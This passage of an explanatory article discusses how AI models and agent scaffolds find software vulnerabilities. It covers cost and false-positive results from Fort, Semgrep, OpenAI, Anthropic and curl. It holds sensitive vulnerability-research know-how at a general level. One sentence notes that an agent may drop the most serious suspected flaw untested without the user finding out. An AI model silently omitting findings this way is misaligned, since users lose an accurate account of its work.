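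Cheaper models can do part of the work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek 3.2 completed all of Forescout's basic test tasks for less than $0.70. It is less clear whether such models can find a flaw in a large program.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort founded AISLE, which sells such a system. The main test used a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system. The faulty function copies up to 400 bytes of login data from the network into a buffer with 96 bytes left. All eight models that Fort tested recognized the overflow, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

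However, Fort had picked out the function and told the models that the length came from the network, which removed nearly all the search. After a reader asked about false alarms, Fort ran six models three times each on the function before and after its repair. The models reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the old version, but also in 12 of the 18 on the repaired one. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of eight models fully explained it, even when given the right code.

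Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on whole files, with eight runs per model on each file. GPT-5.4 named the faulty FreeBSD function as its main finding in two runs, and the other four models never did. When Semgrep supplied only that function, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the problem in every run. In 40 whole-file runs on OpenBSD, no model fully explained the flaw. Eight runs per model are too few to show that a model can't find a flaw, since a model with an 8% chance of finding it per run would miss it in all eight about half the time.

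In *System Over Model*, Fort then searched without choosing the code in advance. A simple program called nano-analyzer has a cheap model write notes on each file, use the notes to look for flaws, and then challenge its own findings. It can search the rest of the code for text but can't run anything. Using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, it scanned about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel in ten hours.

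Hundreds of findings passed the model's own checks. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest scores, with help from coding assistants, and reported several bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team was investigating another, about 26 years old. All the experiments, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, cost under $100. Cheap models can therefore find real bugs without being shown where to look. But nano-analyzer reliably detected only a few of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's main system had found.

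### Adding the cost of checking

Checking the reports from a scan this cheap can easily cost more than the scan itself. Suppose a search leaves 40 reports, a reviewer needs two hours for each, and an hour costs $100. Checking them then costs $8,000. The total is $28,000 if the model costs $20,000, as in the OpenBSD search, and $8,100 if it costs $100, as in Fort's. Cutting the model's cost by a factor of 200 therefore makes the whole search only about three and a half times cheaper.

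If the cheap model left 400 reports and someone checked them all, the total would rise to $80,100. Fort avoided this cost by reviewing only the highest-scoring findings, so hundreds went unexamined. A proof of concept also saves reviewers time, so paying for a model that can produce one may lower the total cost.

### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

Whether a more expensive model helps depends on what limits the search. In Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points, Sonnet 4.6 caused about as many crashes as the more expensive Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview caused far more crashes, and more severe ones. In the tests on Windows services, the same models triggered none of 40 flaws at first and more than 20 once they had the right tools.

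A scaffold helps most when a model can recognize a flaw but doesn't look in the right place or can't run the program. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs with nano-analyzer, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's simpler test. Fort already knew the flaw and had tailored the prompts to memory errors, so some of the gain may not carry over to other flaws. The small Qwen model's failure in IronCurtain suggests that no scaffold has yet made up for a model's inability to follow the reasoning.

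### How researchers work with agents

Bajaj and colleagues at Arizona State University divide the work into five phases: reconnaissance, scoping, hypothesis, verification and use. During reconnaissance, an agent works out what a program does, where outside data enters and which libraries it contains. In the program that contains `read_records`, the agent would note that the program accepts messages from the network after a handshake.

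Scoping means choosing which parts of the program to examine and which kinds of flaw to look for. Old flaws are a useful guide. In one project, researchers used agents to rewrite 24 C libraries in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. They then gave an agent the history of each C library's flaws and asked it to look for the same mistakes in the Rust version. One pass found an average of several reintroduced flaws per library, even though the agents that wrote the Rust code had been told to avoid them.

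In the hypothesis phase, the agent proposes specific flaws, such as a multiplication that wraps around. For firmware, the researchers used separate agents for subjects such as Bluetooth and GPS, so that each agent's limited context held only relevant material. An agent may still think of ten possible flaws and drop the most serious one without testing it, and the user may never find out.

Confirming a flaw can take much more work than spotting it. An agent flagged a possible use-after-free in Apple's kernel. Triggering it required a long exchange over a network, and existing software for the protocol wasn't flexible enough, so the agent wrote its own version of one side of the exchange. The flaw, now CVE-2026-28982, was more than ten years old. For some web applications, the researchers also repaired the suspicious code and reran the proof of concept to see whether it stopped working.

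The last phase covers what people do with a confirmed flaw, such as reporting it, finding its cause or fixing it. They often begin by discarding most of the findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

People still choose the targets, decide which users and machines a program should trust, and judge whether a flaw is serious enough to report. They also step in when an agent is stuck. An agent assessing what an attacker could do with the race condition in Linux's bonding driver failed at one step for two days, until an expert solved it using an unrelated part of the kernel. Provos likewise took over to judge the severity of the flaw that GLM 5.1 found.

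Companies with early access to Mythos Preview said it saved them a lot of labour. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Palo Alto Networks said that models like Mythos Preview did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla said the model was as good as elite researchers but had found no new classes of flaw. These are the companies' own judgments, not controlled comparisons.

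### Scanning a repository and scanning each change

Developers can also run an agent on their own code before they release it. Scanning the whole repository can find old flaws, but repeating the scan after every small change would be expensive. Scanning only the change is cheaper, but the agent still needs to read other code. For example, if a developer deletes the line in another file that limits messages to 1,000 records, the multiplication in `read_records` becomes dangerous even though the change doesn't touch it.

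OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that does both kinds of scan. When first connected to a project, Aardvark reads the whole repository and writes a threat model, which describes what the program has to protect, whom it trusts and where an attacker could send input. It also scans the project's history for existing flaws. Aardvark then compares each new change with the threat model and the rest of the code, tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and proposes a patch for a person to review.

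OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security in March 2026 and lets teams edit the threat model. An error in the threat model can cause the agent to miss a real flaw. For example, if the threat model includes the false assumption that only trusted machines can send records, the agent may dismiss the overflow in `read_records` as harmless.

Many projects use continuous integration, a system that automatically builds and tests every change. They can set it to keep a change out of the main code until every check passes. OpenAI found that only about 1.2% of changes introduce bugs, so if projects blocked changes based on an agent's review alone, even a fairly accurate agent would block more good changes than bad ones.

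An agent's answer can also vary from run to run. If it misses a flawed change 10% of the time, a developer who runs the check three times has a 27% chance of seeing the change pass at least once. A proof of concept that reliably crashes the program is a better reason to block a merge than the agent's verdict, and the project can keep it as a permanent test. Many authorization flaws never cause a crash, so a person usually has to review warnings about them.

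*Claude Security* describes Anthropic's competing product, which runs scheduled scans and suggests a patch for each confirmed finding. A developer must approve each patch.

### Results from use

OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that Codex Security scanned 1.2 million changes in 30 days and made 11,353 findings it rated high severity or critical, about one per 106 changes. OpenAI did not report how many were correct. It said false positives had fallen by more than half but gave no starting rate. Fourteen findings in open-source software received CVEs. OpenAI's examples include the high-severity OpenSSL flaw credited to AISLE.

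Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in OpenAI's test repositories, while Codex Security found 11.3% of the authorization flaws in Semgrep's test. Semgrep sells a rival product, and the two tests used different flaws, but the gap is still a good reason not to expect 92% on a new project.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner rescans whole projects from time to time, looking for new flaws and ones it missed before. Maintainers can tell it which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that security testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for reporting, 11 were duplicates and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that the reports OpenSSL received from Anthropic were as good as those written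 by people, and sometimes better.

Curl's maintainers had a worse experience, confirming only five of 45 reported vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and one as medium, so they were less severe than the 97 serious ones. Stenberg wrote that about 43% of curl's earlier vulnerability reports in 2026 had turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the scanner's. The scanner also tended to report problems that no user had run into. Curl paid nothing for the scan, but two weeks after the reports arrived, 11 of the bugs still needed attention, and the team had not analyzed another 23 findings that the scanner had labelled as ordinary bugs.
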